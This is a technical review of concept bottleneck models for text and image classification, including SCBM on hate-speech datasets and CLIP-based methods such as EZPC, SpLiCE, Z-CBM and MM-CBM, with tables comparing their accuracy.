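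"Exclusionary" is also among the top ten adjectives for the hate-speech comment and the neutral comment that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues print beside this one. A high gated score means that an adjective is a strong input to the final network, but readers can't tell from it which class the adjective favours, because the hidden layer mixes all the adjectives. The meeting robot's formula is easier to read in this respect because each concept has a single signed weight. Llama also scores a comment's context as if it were part of the comment. It gave the hate-speech example high scores for "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which describe the earlier comment and not the reply.

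Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tried to make the lists shorter and more distinctive by adding a penalty during training. They compute each adjective's average gated score in every class, multiply the averages for each pair of classes and add the products. The penalty is the mean of these sums over all adjectives. An adjective with averages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three classes contributes 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.47, while one with averages of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05 contributes only about 0.06. Training therefore favours adjectives that are active in a single class.

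The penalty lowered macro-F1 by about one point, and far fewer adjectives stayed highly active. It also reduced the overlap between classes but didn't eliminate it. For example, the number of adjectives shared by the top eight for counter speech and the top eight for neutral speech fell from six to four.

### Do the labels or the concepts bring the gain?

The tests used five public datasets, each with its own question:

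| Dataset | Texts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GermEval | German posts from X | offensive or other |
| ELF22 | replies to trolls on Reddit, some written by annotators | overt or covert trolling |
| HS-CS | Reddit comments with context | hate, neutral or counter speech |
| CONAN | written responses to hate speech | seven types, such as facts, humour or question |
| TSNH | YouTube comments | counter speech or not |

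The next table compares SCBM with several alternatives in macro-F1. XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual text model built on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of it on the same class labels that SCBM learned from, without concepts. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | GermEval | ELF22 | HS-CS | CONAN | TSNH | Average |
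|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.109 | 0.503 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.1, asked directly | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.270 | 0.203 | 0.438 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4o, five examples per class | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.390 | 0.763 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| Logistic regression on conventional text features | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.413 | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.514 |
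| Logistic regression on adjective scores | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
| SCBM | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.685 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.747 | 0.645 | 0.524 | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.678 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.713 |
| SCBM combined with XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.768 | 0.685 | 0.551 | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.696 |

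Llama did little better than guessing when prompted directly, but SCBM averaged 0.685 using Llama's adjective scores. This looks like the meeting robot's advantage over GPT-4, and the same objection applies, because SCBM was trained on thousands of labels and Llama was given none. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on the labels without the concepts. Its smaller version nearly matched SCBM, and its larger version did better than SCBM on average and on three of the five datasets. Most of SCBM's lead over direct prompting therefore probably comes from the labels.

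The results for HS-CS suggest that models learn a dataset's conventions from its labels. GPT-4o scored below random guessing there, and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues point out that even the neutral class contains toxic language. The dataset also counts the comment about the Queen film as counter speech, although the complaint it answers isn't hateful. A model can hardly guess such conventions without examples. Five examples per class raised GPT-4o's average from 0.504 to 0.660, and on CONAN it then beat every fine-tuned model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might need even fewer examples.

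GermEval is the exception, since GPT-4o beat all the trained models there without being given any examples. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues suspect that the dataset was in GPT-4o's training data, but they can't check. Offensive language may also be a more familiar category than covert trolling.

The concepts do help when the classifier is simple. With the same labels, logistic regression reached 0.514 on conventional text features and 0.670 on the adjective scores. This supports part of the argument for the meeting robot, that a small formula is easier to learn from meaningful inputs. But the adjective scores also carry knowledge from a model with 8 billion parameters. Like the meeting study, this one includes no regression on embeddings (here Llama's own) to separate the two effects. The regression on adjective scores is only 1.5 points below SCBM, so a decision layer with one readable weight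 per adjective and class would perform almost as well.

SCBM beat the latest published result on four of the five datasets and fell short on HS-CS, where the published score is 0.610. XLM-RoBERTa-large also beat the published results on the same four, which weakens this evidence for SCBM. On CONAN, SCBM beat the published 0.620 by only one point. The GermEval comparison may not be like for like, because the published 0.718 comes from a system for finding toxic, engaging and fact-claiming comments, while SCBM sorted posts into offensive and other.

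The exact choice of adjectives also matters less than the social scientists' role suggests. GPT-4o wrote a list of 321 adjectives that included only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms. Replacing the experts' list with this one lowered macro-F1 by 0.3 points on GermEval and 1.9 on TSNH. With random subsets of the experts' list, test performance levelled off at about 100 adjectives.

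On GermEval, shuffling the scores for "insulting" among the posts lowered macro-F1 by 3.7 points, while shuffling the scores for any other adjective changed it little. Whether a post is insulting is almost the same question as whether it is offensive. SCBM may therefore do well on this dataset partly because one adjective nearly restates the target question, and less because the adjectives break that question into simpler judgements.

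### What do the adjectives miss?

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also fed the adjective scores and XLM-RoBERTa-base's embedding of the text into a joint classifier. They report an average gain of 1.8%, which matches the difference between XLM-RoBERTa-base alone (0.678) and the combination (0.696), so it measures what the adjectives add to the transformer. Adding the embedding to the adjective scores gives a smaller gain of 1.1 points, from 0.685 to 0.696, and this comparison bears on what the adjectives miss.

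The effect varied widely around this average. Adding the embeddings raised macro-F1 by 8.4 points on CONAN and 2.4 on TSNH but lowered it by 0.8 to 3.0 points on the other three datasets. The classifier still receives the adjective scores, so the losses probably come from fitting a much larger model to a few thousand texts rather than from lost information. The 1.1-point average is therefore a poor estimate of the information the adjectives miss. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that the adjectives capture most of what is useful. This fits GermEval, ELF22 and HS-CS, where even XLM-RoBERTa-large is at most half a point better than SCBM, but not CONAN, where the larger model leads by 11.6 points.

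The task in CONAN is to classify responses by type, and some types have little to do with tone. A question may be friendly or hostile, and "unrelated" describes how a response relates to the comment before it. The results of a small user study are consistent with this. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated five adjectives for each of eight CONAN responses. They found 62.0% of the adjectives relevant for responses that state facts and 51.3% for those that denounce hate, but only 24.7% for questions and 30.0% for humour.

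The combined model also loses the main property of a CBM. Its decision depends partly on an embedding whose dimensions have no names, so a moderator who corrects every adjective score still can't control the result.

### How earlier text models divide the work

SCBM followed three other text models with concept layers:

- **Text Bottleneck Models (TBMs)**, by Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*.
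- **C3M**, by Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*.
- **CB-LLM**, by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*.

They differ in how much they leave to the large model:

| Model | Source of the concept list | Source of the training scores | Trained parts | Prompts a large model for each new text? |
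|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | linear decision layer | yes |
| C3M | people and ChatGPT | people and ChatGPT | text encoder, concept layer and linear decision layer | no |
| CB-LLM | ChatGPT | similarity of text embeddings | concept layer and linear decision layer | no |
| SCBM | social scientists | Llama 3.1 | gate and small network | yes |

*ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on extracting structured data from clinical notes, describes how a TBM builds its concept list in rounds. After each round of training, the language model looks at the texts with the largest errors and proposes more concepts that might explain them, such as "service" or "food quality" for restaurant reviews. GPT-4 assigns each concept a category instead of a probability. Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, but it needs several GPT-4 queries per text. This limited the tests to about 250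 texts from each dataset, as Sun and colleagues note in a 2024 preprint.

C3M starts from a few concepts that people chose and labelled. For film reviews, these were acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. ChatGPT suggested more, such as the soundtrack, and labelled each concept in each review as positive, negative or unknown. A smaller text model then learned to predict the concepts and the sentiment together. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Tan and colleagues trained on blends of two reviews, a technique called MixUp. A blend might combine 80% of one review's embedding, concept labels and sentiment label with 20% of the other's.

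On restaurant reviews, a standard RoBERTa model reached 73.1% accuracy, and the version with a concept layer reached 69.9%. MixUp raised the latter to 72.9% and increased the share of correctly predicted concepts from 91.5% to 96.3%. Careless use of ChatGPT's labels can thus lower accuracy, but most of the loss is avoidable. Because C3M is trained jointly, its concept scores are open to leakage.

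Tan and colleagues also report a large gain on film reviews. They deliberately kept only 100 reviews with human concept labels, then added reviews with concept labels from ChatGPT, which raised the RoBERTa concept model from 82.3% to 98.5%. But the added reviews also had sentiment labels, and the standard model without concepts rose from 84.1% to 99.1% on the same data. As with the hate-speech results, the extra sentiment labels are enough to explain the gain.

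In CB-LLM, ChatGPT writes the concepts. A text-embedding model then scores each training text by its similarity to each concept, without using prompts, much as CLIP does for images. A concept layer on a pretrained language model learns these scores. Sun and colleagues report accuracy close to that of opaque text classifiers and sometimes above it.

Later methods rely even less on the large model. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to label the concepts, without human labels or annotations from a large model. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, drop the trained decision layer and classify texts only by their similarity to the concepts, because a handful of examples is too few to train that layer.

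### Learning the concepts first and naming them later

All these models start with a list of words and fit scores to it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reverses the order by learning the scores first. It attaches small modules to several layers of a pretrained text model. Each module turns the values for every token into a short list of numbers, and a learned gate suppresses those that don't apply to that token. The model pools the results for the whole text and predicts the class from them. Extra terms in the training loss encourage the model to use few of these numbers and discourage overlap between them.

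Ranjbar and colleagues train their model without using a large model to propose or score concepts. After training, they collect the phrases that activate each dimension most strongly. Two language models then propose names for the dimension, and a third chooses one. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which concepts matter, but can't be sure that a dimension will have a clear meaning.

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On GoEmotions, where the model must recognise 28 emotions and neutral states in short comments, an ordinary RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.523 and the concept version 0.459. The loss was largest for rare emotions. The concept version's macro-F1 rose to 0.509 when Ranjbar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the task before adding the concept modules. On toxic comments, the F1 for the main toxicity label fell only from 0.716 to 0.708. On news articles with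 four topics, the concept version's accuracy was 94.4%, against 94.8% for RoBERTa and 94.5% for CB-LLM in a single run.

To check that the model uses its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the dimensions that most supported a toxic label. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same number of random dimensions. This check doesn't show that the dimensions have meaningful names. On GoEmotions, the same kind of removal affected a version without the extra loss terms even more, although that version's dimensions overlapped more.

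Ranjbar and colleagues also used the dimensions to make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. They froze the model and trained only a weight for each dimension and label, plus a small correction to each label's constant term. Afterwards, swapping the identity terms in a comment for others changed the toxicity logit by 0.236 on average, down from 0.448. F1 fell by about one point, and the model became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention an identity group above harmless comments that don't.

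## How much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy survives a projection onto named concepts?

In Ozdemir and colleagues' main test, EZPC, which scores an image and each class name on the same list of concepts, kept at least 97% of CLIP's accuracy on four of the five image datasets and 91% on the fifth. Neither EZPC nor CLIP gets class labels in this test, so labels can't explain the result. This avoids a problem in the meeting and hate-speech studies, where the concept models learned from class labels that the directly prompted language models mostly hadn't received.

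### One contribution per concept

EZPC's class score, vA · tA, is a sum with one contribution per concept: the image's score on the concept times the class name's. Here is a made-up example with a photograph of a heron, two classes and three concepts:

| Concept | Image | "heron" | "flamingo" | Contribution to "heron" | Contribution to "flamingo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has feathers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
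| pink body | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| grey body | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Class score | | | | 0.210 | 0.190 |

EZPC picks "heron". "Has feathers" contributes the most to the "heron" score, but it adds the same amount to "flamingo", so it doesn't affect the choice. "Grey body" adds 0.060 more to "heron" than to "flamingo", which outweighs the 0.040 more that "pink body" adds to "flamingo".

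EZPC explains a prediction by listing the ten concepts that contribute most to the predicted class. In the example, the list would start with "has feathers". To see why the answer was "heron" and not "flamingo", a user has to subtract one class's contributions from the other's.

### Training the matrix to imitate CLIP

For each dataset, Ozdemir and colleagues train the matrix A on images from 80% of the classes, called seen classes, and set the other 20% aside as unseen classes.

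The untrained matrix, which holds CLIP's embeddings of the concept phrases, doesn't work. Ozdemir and colleagues report in their supplement that on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it correctly classifies 1.3% of images from seen classes and none from unseen classes. This is probably because the phrases' embeddings are similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between different phrases. A class name that lies close to their shared direction therefore scores high on almost every concept, and the model can choose it whatever the image shows. An accuracy of 1.3% is about one in 80, which is what a model gets if it assigns every image to the same seen class.

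Training then balances the matching loss, which keeps A near these starting values, against the reconstruction loss, which moves EZPC's class probabilities towards CLIP's. For one image, the reconstruction loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p × ln(p / q), summed over the seen classes, where p is the probability EZPC gives a class and q is the probability CLIP gives it. This loss makes the procedure distillation in the strict sense, and only A is trained.

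The formula in the paper applies the softmax to the similarities without the factor of about 100 that CLIP normally uses. This is equivalent to a temperature of 100 in Hinton and colleagues' terms, and it makes both distributions almost flat. If CLIP's similarities for the heron photograph are 0.28 and 0.24, EZPC's probability for "heron" is 50.5% and CLIP's is 51.0%, and the divergence is only about 0.00005. With the factor of 100, the same scores would give 88% for EZPC and 98% for CLIP, and a divergence of about 0.13. The divergences that Ozdemir and colleagues report, all below 0.0001, are therefore weak evidence that EZPC reproduces CLIP's decisions.

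A more direct measure is how often EZPC and CLIP choose the same class. They agree on 92.9% of the images in ImageNet-100, 84.0% in CUB (a dataset of 200 bird species) and 72.4% in ImageNet-1k, the full 1,000-class set. So for more than a quarter of the ImageNet-1k images, EZPC's list of concepts explains an answer that CLIP didn't give.

EZPC's class score is v × A × Aᵀ × tᵀ, where ᵀ marks a transpose, while CLIP's is v × tᵀ. The two methods therefore rank the classes identically for every image if A × Aᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. For ImageNet, A has 4,751 columns, while the embedding from the version of CLIP in the main tests has 1,024 numbers, so the concept layer is wider than its input and does not have to discard any information.

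A much shorter concept list loses information. Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on random subsets of the concepts and measured the harmonic mean of accuracy over seen and unseen classes on ImageNet-100. It was 0.558 with 250 concepts, 0.672 with 1,000 and 0.682 with all 4,751, compared with 0.693 for CLIP. A matrix with 250 columns can preserve at most 250 of the 1,024 dimensions.

### Two methods that rebuild the image embedding

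The main test compares EZPC with two methods that need no training for the task. Both methods approximate the image embedding by a weighted sum of concept embeddings, then compare the result with the class names as CLIP would. They solve an optimisation problem for every image, while EZPC learns one matrix and reuses it.

SpLiCE looks for a short description. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, after removing near-duplicates. For each image, an optimiser chooses the weights that minimise

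squared distance between the image embedding and the weighted sum + penalty × sum of the weights

The penalty sets most weights to zero, leaving 5 to 20 concepts in the main experiments. Weights cannot be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, the main concepts include "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the breed well.

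CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so a sum of text embeddings with positive weights can't equal an image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average phrase embedding from each phrase before the optimisation, then add the image average back afterwards. This image average also affects the class scores, but it has no concept name.

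The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts roughly by addition. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures on a blank canvas. The combined image's embedding was close to an even mix of the two separate embeddings, with average weights of 0.48 and 0.45, but the mix had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real embedding.

SpLiCE's accuracy depends on how many concepts it may use. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, it scored 66% on scenes from SUN397, close to CLIP's 67%, but 83% on the objects in VOC 2007, where CLIP scored 92%. With 512 concepts, it matched CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet and slightly exceeded CLIP on two other datasets. Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 concepts because people find longer explanations hard to follow.

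Accuracy depends on which words are in the vocabulary as well as how many. A dictionary of 15,000 random vectors rebuilt the embeddings about as closely as the real words did, but classification was much worse. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the content of an image and miss other information in the embedding that classification doesn't need. Their vocabulary is weakest on fine distinctions, because one or two common words can't easily describe a "red-breasted merganser", and ImageNet contains many such species. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but users learn little when a model explains "merganser" by the concept "merganser".

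Z-CBM, from *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025), uses a far larger vocabulary of about 5 million noun phrases drawn from four collections of image captions. For each image, it retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose embeddings are most similar to the image's, then weights them using much the same optimisation as SpLiCE, except that weights may be negative. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier in a coat, the weighted phrases included "white wheaten dog", "cosy doggy jumper" and, with a negative weight, "maltese dog terrier". Yamaguchi and colleagues set the penalty so that more than 10% of the candidates, or over 200 phrases per image, have nonzero weights.

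In the Z-CBM paper's own tests, Z-CBM did slightly better than CLIP, averaging 54.3% against 53.7% over 12 datasets and reaching 62.7% against 61.9% on ImageNet. The paper attributes the gain to the gap between image and text embeddings, because a reconstruction made of text embeddings lies closer to the class names than the original image embedding does. The advantage disappeared with two of the strongest models tested. With one of them, OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.3%.

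Much of this accuracy comes from the size of the vocabulary. Z-CBM reached 59.2% on ImageNet with about 4,000 concepts that GPT-3 wrote for the ImageNet classes, 61.5% with 45,000 caption phrases, and 62.7% with all 5 million. Larger vocabularies describe images more precisely, but they are also more likely to contain phrases that nearly restate the class, as "maltese dog terrier" does for a neighbouring breed. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' method, removing phrases that closely resemble class names is optional.

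### What the direct comparison found

In the main test, every method classified images among all the classes of a dataset, seen and unseen together. Ozdemir and colleagues combined the accuracy on seen classes (S) and unseen classes (U) into the harmonic mean, 2 × S × U / (S + U), which is low if either accuracy is low. On the birds, EZPC reached 0.457 on seen species and 0.473 on unseen species, for a harmonic mean of 0.465.

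| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.365 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.189 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.282 |

EZPC lost about one point or less of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on four datasets and five points on ImageNet-1k. It did better than SpLiCE on every dataset and better than Z-CBM on all but Places365.

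"Unseen" here means that the matrix A wasn't trained on the class. CLIP's own training data may have included any of the classes, so the useful test of A is to compare EZPC's accuracy loss on seen and unseen classes. By this measure, A works almost as well for class names it wasn't trained on. The two losses differ by at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, CUB and Places365. On ImageNet-100, EZPC lost 0.5 points on seen classes and 1.7 on unseen ones, and on ImageNet-1k it lost 4.5 and 5.4.

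GPT-3 wrote the concept lists from the names of all the classes in each dataset, including those later used as unseen classes. The list for CUB therefore contains features of species that the test treats as new. A stricter test would use a list written from the names of the seen classes only.

### Why the rivals did better in their own papers

Z-CBM's accuracy on birds is the most puzzling result in the table. Yamaguchi and colleagues reported 51.75% on bird species, almost the same as CLIP's 51.80%, while Ozdemir and colleagues measured 18.9% against CLIP's 47.4%. Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly used the ViT-B/32 image encoder, whereas Ozdemir and colleagues used RN50, a version of CLIP's encoder based on ResNet-50. CLIP's own accuracy differed by only 4.4 points, but the change of encoder may have affected Z-CBM more, because Ozdemir and colleagues kept its default settings and Yamaguchi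 and colleagues had probably chosen the penalty for ViT-B/32 embeddings. A different concept bank could also lower accuracy, although even the 45,000 phrases from the smallest caption collection gave 46.7% on birds in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests.

Ozdemir and colleagues also tested EZPC with ViT-B/32, but they give no ViT-B/32 results for Z-CBM or SpLiCE. Running all three with that encoder would show how much of EZPC's lead depends on using RN50. At the end of March 2026, Ozdemir and colleagues' repository contained only a notice that the code was coming soon, so outsiders couldn't yet check the settings there.

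SpLiCE's poor result on birds is easier to explain, because its vocabulary of common words and two-word phrases was already too coarse for the animal species in ImageNet, and CUB consists entirely of bird species. EZPC had 370 concepts written for these birds, in addition to the ImageNet list.

The methods also differ in how many concepts they use and whether they train on the target dataset. By default, SpLiCE describes an image with a couple of dozen concepts at most, while EZPC adds up contributions from thousands. Of the three methods, only EZPC trains on images from the target dataset, though without their labels. The table therefore shows that a trained, dense concept layer keeps more of CLIP's accuracy than an untrained, sparse one. It doesn't show which method is best at a given number of concepts, and SpLiCE's results with 512 concepts suggest that the gap would shrink if SpLiCE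 could use more concepts.

EZPC's advantage in speed is clearer. On one graphics processor, it took 5.90 milliseconds per image, against 5.77 for CLIP alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Ozdemir and colleagues measured 339 milliseconds for SpLiCE and 542 for Z-CBM. Yamaguchi and colleagues reported about 55 milliseconds for Z-CBM on an older processor, so the tenfold difference may partly reflect how each group ran the code. Even at 55 milliseconds, Z-CBM would take about nine times as long as EZPC.

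### Accuracy against readable concepts

The weight λ controls how far training may move the columns of A away from the concept phrases to match CLIP. The next table shows its effect on ImageNet-100. For the first two columns of results, the model chose only among the 80 seen classes or only among the 20 unseen ones. For the harmonic mean, it chose among all 100.

| λ | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
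|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.377 | 0.508 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.654 | 0.820 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 0.699 | 0.851 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.859 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.857 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.855 | 0.693 |

At a λ of 0.01, the columns stay so close to the phrases that accuracy on seen classes is only about half of CLIP's. At 10 and above, EZPC matches CLIP, but its explanations get worse. Ozdemir and colleagues illustrate this with an indigo bunting, a small blue songbird. At a λ of 1, the concepts that contribute most are "a vibrant blue color", "a blue body" and "a small songbird". At 100, the top concept is "a whiptail lizard", and the top ten also include "a radiator cap" and "a corset".

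They chose a λ of 1 for most datasets and 5 for CUB and Places365, where the higher value gave better accuracy and better-looking explanations. They measured the accuracy but appear to have judged the explanations by looking at examples, so a different reader might prefer another value.

In the extreme case, training without the matching loss gives a harmonic mean of 0.693, the same as CLIP's, so the names contribute nothing to accuracy. A model can keep CLIP's accuracy even with meaningless concepts, because many matrices reproduce CLIP's scores and most of them have columns that nobody could name.

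The columns move a long way even at a λ of 1. After training, the average cosine similarity between a column and its own phrase is 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts kept their meaning, but two different phrases start out more similar than that, at 0.69 on average. This may not be a serious problem, because training could have shifted all the columns in the same direction and left the differences between them intact. It would help to know how often the phrase closest to a column is its own.

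### How much of a decision do ten concepts explain?

Bhalla and colleagues keep their descriptions short so that people can read all of them, but EZPC does not limit the number of concepts. On ImageNet-100, an average of 490 concepts per image each contribute more than 0.01 to the class score, although half of the images have 190 or fewer. Those 490 contributions add up to at least 4.9, while the ten largest add up to 0.23 on average, so the ten concepts that a user sees make up less than 5% of the positive contributions.

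To test whether the top concepts matter, Ozdemir and colleagues removed them and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the largest contributor changed 5.9% of predictions and removing the top ten changed 16.9%, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. The top ten have more influence than other concepts, but five out of six predictions stay the same without them. Ozdemir and colleagues argue that sparsity isn't necessary because the ranking still identifies the most influential concepts. This is reasonable for a user who wants a rough idea of what CLIP associates with an image, but ten concepts out of several hundred are too few for someone who needs to check or correct the whole basis of a decision.

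### Stronger models and new datasets

EZPC also works with better image-text models. The figures are harmonic means on ImageNet-100:

| Model | Without concepts | With EZPC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.693 | 0.682 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.709 | 0.705 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.828 | 0.822 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO400M/14 | 0.880 | 0.878 |

With SigLIP, a later model from Google, the loss is only 0.2 points. Better embeddings seem to reduce the accuracy lost in the projection, although the trend isn't perfectly regular. The encoder comparison covers only ImageNet-100, where EZPC lost little to begin with, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would reduce the loss on ImageNet-1k, the dataset where it was largest.

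In a second series of tests, Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on ImageNet-100 and applied it to CIFAR-100 and CUB without further training. On CUB, accuracy among the 200 bird species was 47.1% for CLIP and 46.1% for EZPC. With the ImageNet-100 classes added as possible answers, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two datasets was 0.526 for CLIP and 0.515 for EZPC. This result partly answers the objection about the concept lists, because the ImageNet-100 list doesn't include the concepts written for CUB, though it does cover the birds in ImageNet.

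On CIFAR-100, accuracy among the dataset's own 100 classes fell from 38.7% with CLIP to 36.3% with EZPC. When ImageNet's classes were also available, EZPC had the higher harmonic mean, 0.409 against CLIP's 0.380. Since EZPC was worse at telling the CIFAR-100 classes apart, the gain must come from assigning fewer CIFAR-100 pictures to ImageNet classes. It reflects how training shifted the balance between the two sets of class names more than the quality of the concepts.

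Losses of one to two and a half points on two target datasets suggest that a matrix trained on one dataset can be used on others, but two is a small sample. Shi and colleagues found a larger loss with their multimodal CBM. Its accuracy was on average 9.84% below CLIP's in zero-shot transfer and 3.94% below it after adaptation to the target dataset.

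## What is lost when one concept vocabulary must serve datasets it was not trained on?

Shi and colleagues' multimodal CBM, MM-CBM, had an average transfer loss of 9.84 percentage points, but the loss varied widely between datasets. It was only one or two points on small pictures of everyday objects, but 26 on bird species. EZPC lost about one point on most datasets, although its "zero-shot" test differs from MM-CBM's.

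### Two layers that share one concept list

MM-CBM has one concept layer for images and another for text. Each layer turns an embedding from CLIP's frozen encoders into a score for every concept on a shared list. The scores of an image and a text can therefore be multiplied concept by concept.

The labels for the two layers come from different models. On a dataset with classes, Shi and colleagues use the object detector OWLv2 to search each image for the concepts that belong to its class. A concept is labelled 1 if OWLv2 detects it with enough confidence and 0 if not. Every other concept on the list is also labelled 0, without being searched for. In a check of 151 images, people agreed with 90.7% of OWLv2's positive labels. But they also judged a sample of the unsearched concepts that a trained model had scored highly, and found 72.9% of them present, which means many of the zeros are wrong.

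For text, a sentence-embedding model measures how similar a class name or caption is to each concept. For example, "barbershop" and "a customer" have a similarity of 0.36. Class names alone give the text layer little variety to learn from, so a vision-language model also generates at least 50 sentences per class, such as "The peafowl is pecking at the ground."

Training minimises

total loss = (1 − λ) × interpretability loss + λ × task loss

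with λ set to 0.2. The interpretability loss measures how far the concept scores are from the labels. For images, it treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question. For text, it compares the whole list of scores with the list of similarities by their cosine, after cubing both so that the strongest concepts count most. The task loss falls when an image matches its own class better than the other classes.

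To compare an image with a text, MM-CBM sets all negative concept scores to zero, multiplies the remaining scores concept by concept and adds up the largest products, usually five. It then divides the sum by the lengths of the two lists of scores, treated as vectors, and multiplies it by a learned factor. Here is a made-up example for a photograph of a basset hound, without the learned factor:

| Concept | Image | "basset hound" | "poodle" |
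|---|---|---|---|
| long ears | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| short legs | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| curly fur | −0.5 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Sum of products, negatives set to zero | | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Score after division by the lengths | | 0.89 | 0.40 |

If the negative scores stayed in, −0.5 and −0.3 for "curly fur" would multiply to +0.15, so the image and the name would match slightly better because neither has anything to do with curly fur.

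The text layer computes concept scores from a class name, and these scores replace the weights that an ordinary decision layer learns from labelled images. A user can therefore add a class by typing its name. Longer queries also work. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, "crane, the animal" retrieved a bird rather than a construction machine.

MM-CBM's concept list is fixed after training. Adding a concept requires collecting labels for it and retraining both layers, while SpLiCE and Z-CBM can use a new phrase as soon as CLIP has embedded it.

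### From web captions to seven datasets

For the zero-shot transfer test, Shi and colleagues trained the two layers once on CC12M, a large collection of web images with captions. They used the concept list that Bhalla and colleagues had compiled for SpLiCE, which contains 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. They then tested the same model on every dataset, without training it on any images or labels from those datasets. The class names served only as queries during the test. In this setting, the score was the sum of all the products, not just the largest five.

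The adaptation setting isn't zero-shot, because the layers were trained on each dataset's labelled images. GPT-3.5 wrote a new concept list for each dataset's classes, and each score used only five concepts. The baseline is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings with the same labels. Accuracy is given as a percentage, and losses are in percentage points.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | MM-CBM, transfer | Loss | CLIP, trained classifier | MM-CBM, adapted | Loss |
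|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 96.2 | 95.3 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 77.9 | 75.7 | 2.2 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 3.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 50.2 | 5.1 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 6.5 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 92.9 | 84.3 | 8.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 75.3 | 66.1 | 9.2 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 2.0 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 93.5 | 76.6 | 16.9 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 3.9 |
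| CUB (birds) | 62.3 | 36.3 | 26.0 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 9.5 |
| Average | 79.1 | 69.2 | 9.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 3.9 |

Without the bird images, the average transfer loss would be about 7.2 points. MM-CBM can make far more mistakes than CLIP even where its accuracy looks respectable. It misclassifies 23.4% of the pet images, compared with 6.5% for CLIP.

MM-CBM was still much more accurate than earlier concept models under Shi and colleagues' zero-shot conditions. Over the same seven datasets, LaBo averaged 40.8% and the more recent ALBM averaged 53.7%. Both also scored far below CLIP on birds, with 16.2% and 25.0%.

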